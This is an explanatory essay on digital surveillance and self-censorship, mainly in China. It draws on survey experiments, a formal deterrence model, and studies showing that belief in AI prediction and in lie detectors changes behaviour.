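Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, asked 2,133 Chinese internet users in the spring of 2023 how much they supported four kinds of surveillance. Everyone first read that surveillance helped fight crime and control the pandemic. One group also read that the state could use it to analyze people's daily lives, another read that the state had used it to suppress dissent, and a third read both. The examples were real and included the health codes that officials had used against bank depositors.

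| Type of surveillance | Average support (1 to 4) | Change after reading about both uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phone locations | 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analyzing messages, searches and purchases | 2.2 | −0.22 |

Learning about political uses reduced support for all four types of surveillance, but the type mattered much more. People accepted cameras but, on average, opposed having their phones analyzed. This is a problem for a government that wants to predict individuals' behavior, because prediction needs the kind of data people least want to give up. But Chen and Zhan measured opinions, not resistance, and people who dislike phone monitoring may have no practical way to avoid it.

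Some of the support for cameras is probably sincere. According to the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*, researchers compared more than 22,000 government purchases of surveillance equipment with household surveys from 2016 and 2018. Local residents felt safer where governments had spent more on cameras. Migrants felt safer only if they had strong social ties, especially with their neighbors. Cameras may therefore gain a government more support among people who already feel at home than among the newcomers its police often single out.

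### How far fear distorts the answers

The survey by Chen and Zhan was anonymous, and respondents said they opposed phone monitoring, so fear did not stop everyone from expressing opposition. However, about half of the people who started the questionnaire didn't finish it. This is normal for online surveys, but the most frightened people may have been among those who left.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable than overall levels of support, because the difference between two groups is still correct if fear inflates everyone's answers by the same amount. But reading about repression might itself make people more careful about what they say. Suppose half of a group truly supports surveillance and a fifth of the opponents pretend to, so the survey finds 60 percent support. After reading about repression, only 40 percent truly support it, but a third of the opponents now pretend to,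 so the survey still finds 60 percent. Fear therefore probably makes such experiments understate how much people dislike surveillance after learning about its political use.

Xu tried to reduce self-censorship by using paper questionnaires instead of an online form about online surveillance, and by describing a dispute with a university instead of the government. Both choices made honest answers safer, but the second also made the situation less like opposing a dictatorship. He argues that if surveillance can deter a mild protest, it will deter a dangerous one even more. That is plausible for most students, but someone who has already accepted the risk of prison may respond differently.

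### How the chilling effect works

The best evidence for the chilling effect comes from changes in what people knew about surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers revealed how much internet traffic the United States National Security Agency was monitoring. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* describes research finding that visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately. The revelations made readers aware of the monitoring without making the agency any better at it.

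After a new national security law raised the risk of punishment in Hong Kong, Twitter users there deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political topics. In a 2017 survey, people said they would censor themselves more after a personal legal threat, or if they were certain of government surveillance, than after learning of a law against what they wanted to say.

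*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* gives a formal account of these choices. Let δ be how much dissent a person wants to express, from 0 to 1, β how much she values expressing it, ψ the severity of the punishment, and v the extent of surveillance, also from 0 to 1. The government notices an act of dissent of size δ with probability v + (1 − v)δ, because open defiance is easier to see than a quiet complaint. If the government tolerates no dissent and punishes every offense equally, she speaks out when

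βδ > ψ(v + (1 − v)δ)

Suppose that δ is 0.5, β is 4 and ψ is 3. The left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5 + 1.5v, so she speaks out if v is below a third and stays silent if it is above. The results also hold when people only have rough estimates of these numbers. If she thinks v is 0.6 when it is really 0.1, she will stay silent, although she would speak out if she knew the truth.

The government can also make up for weak surveillance by punishing more harshly. If ψ rises from 3 to 4.5, the right side is at least 2.25, and she stays silent even if she thinks v is zero. With complete surveillance and a severe enough threat, nobody in the model dissents and the government never punishes anyone, provided people find the threat credible.

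Real people also get used to surveillance, which the formula leaves out. Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026) compared two pilot surveillance projects in China with national surveys that happened to coincide with them. It reports that new surveillance significantly increased compliance, but that the effect faded and reinforcing the surveillance did not bring it back. Chen and Zhan think people got used to it and revised their estimates of the risk of disobeying. They measured everyday compliance, so the effect on organized dissent could last longer or shorter.

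### Belief in a machine that sees everything

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that much of AI's power over citizens comes from exaggerated ideas of what it can do. They compare it to the panopticon, a prison the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that one guard could watch any inmate at any moment. The inmates behave because they can't tell when the guard is looking. Similarly, citizens who believe an algorithm sees everything will censor themselves whether or not it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and think it collapses once people see the system fail.

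An experiment supports the first half of the argument. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered online participants two boxes, one holding $1 and the other either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. The experimenters told them, falsely, that an AI had already predicted each person's choice and had put $3 in the second box only if it expected that person to take it alone. Since the contents were fixed, taking both always paid $1 more. Of those told this, 41 percent took only the second box, compared with 26 percent of those who believed that a random wheel had filled it. In a second, larger experiment, the figures were 42 to 45 percent and 15 percent.

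Many of these people seem to have reasoned as though the machine already knew what they would do. The schoolteacher with her petition might likewise never buy a ticket because she assumes the police have foreseen her trip and are waiting at the station. But a dollar is a much smaller sacrifice than a cause, and more than half of the participants took both boxes.

The belief also persisted after repeated wrong predictions. In a five-round version, the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, so anyone who took only the second got nothing and saw the AI's mistake. The share who did this fell over the rounds but was still 31 percent in the last, twice the share in the second experiment's random condition. Anastasopoulos and Lian want democracies to explain publicly what AI can't do. That may help, but participants who knew more about AI were more likely to leave the dollar behind.

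Police have benefited in a similar way from lie detectors that don't work. A field test in an American jail found that software meant to detect lies from stress in the voice caught only 15 percent of arrestees' lies about recent drug use, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008). But *Voice Stress Analysis in a Jail Setting* reports that these arrestees lied much less than those in another study that used the same procedure without the software. Researchers call it the "bogus pipeline" effect when people lie less because they believe a machine can catch them. Different people took part in the two studies, so something else may explain part of the gap.

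The second half of the argument, that people fear surveillance less once they see it fail, has less support. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the red health codes in Henan and the headscarf cameras in Tehran. But the health codes did what officials wanted, and people learned that the state would abuse the system, not that it was weak. Women in Tehran may have learned that being seen was not very dangerous, rather than that the cameras didn't work. Chen and Zhan's participants became less supportive of surveillance after reading about the health codes, but the survey did not measure whether they feared it less.

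China's government also advertises its surveillance in more than one way. Its internet regulator has told users that "the cyber police are right by your side". But *Reassurance and pride* (2026), a study of 8,096 official social media posts about two national camera networks, describes the state as justifying the networks mainly by making people feel reassured and proud. Boasting about catching criminals builds support, and it probably also leads people to overestimate what the police can do. According to an article in The Conversation that draws on interviews from 2019, China's blacklists and social credit systems were scattered and partly manual, and could do little to combine everything known about a citizen. People who believed the systems could do this might have been as careful as if it were true.

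If much of the effect comes from people believing that the system can predict them, a regime could gain from a system that predicts no better than guessing. The gain would be limited to people who know about the system and have something to lose. The system would not help the police decide whom to watch, and more preference falsification would leave the ruler less informed than before. A government could also get much of the same effect without AI. When Naito and Shirado asked people about imagined situations such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction swayed them more than an AI's. Informants and ordinary cameras also deter people. None of these experiments compared people who thought the state was watching them with people who thought it was also predicting them.

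A ruler might not be able to tell a bluff from a working system. In the five-round experiment, the AI's predictions never changed, but their accuracy rose from 51 to 59 percent because participants adapted to them. A security service that bought a useless system and then saw fewer protests could easily conclude that the system predicted well, and might rely on it when deciding how many officers to send to a demonstration.
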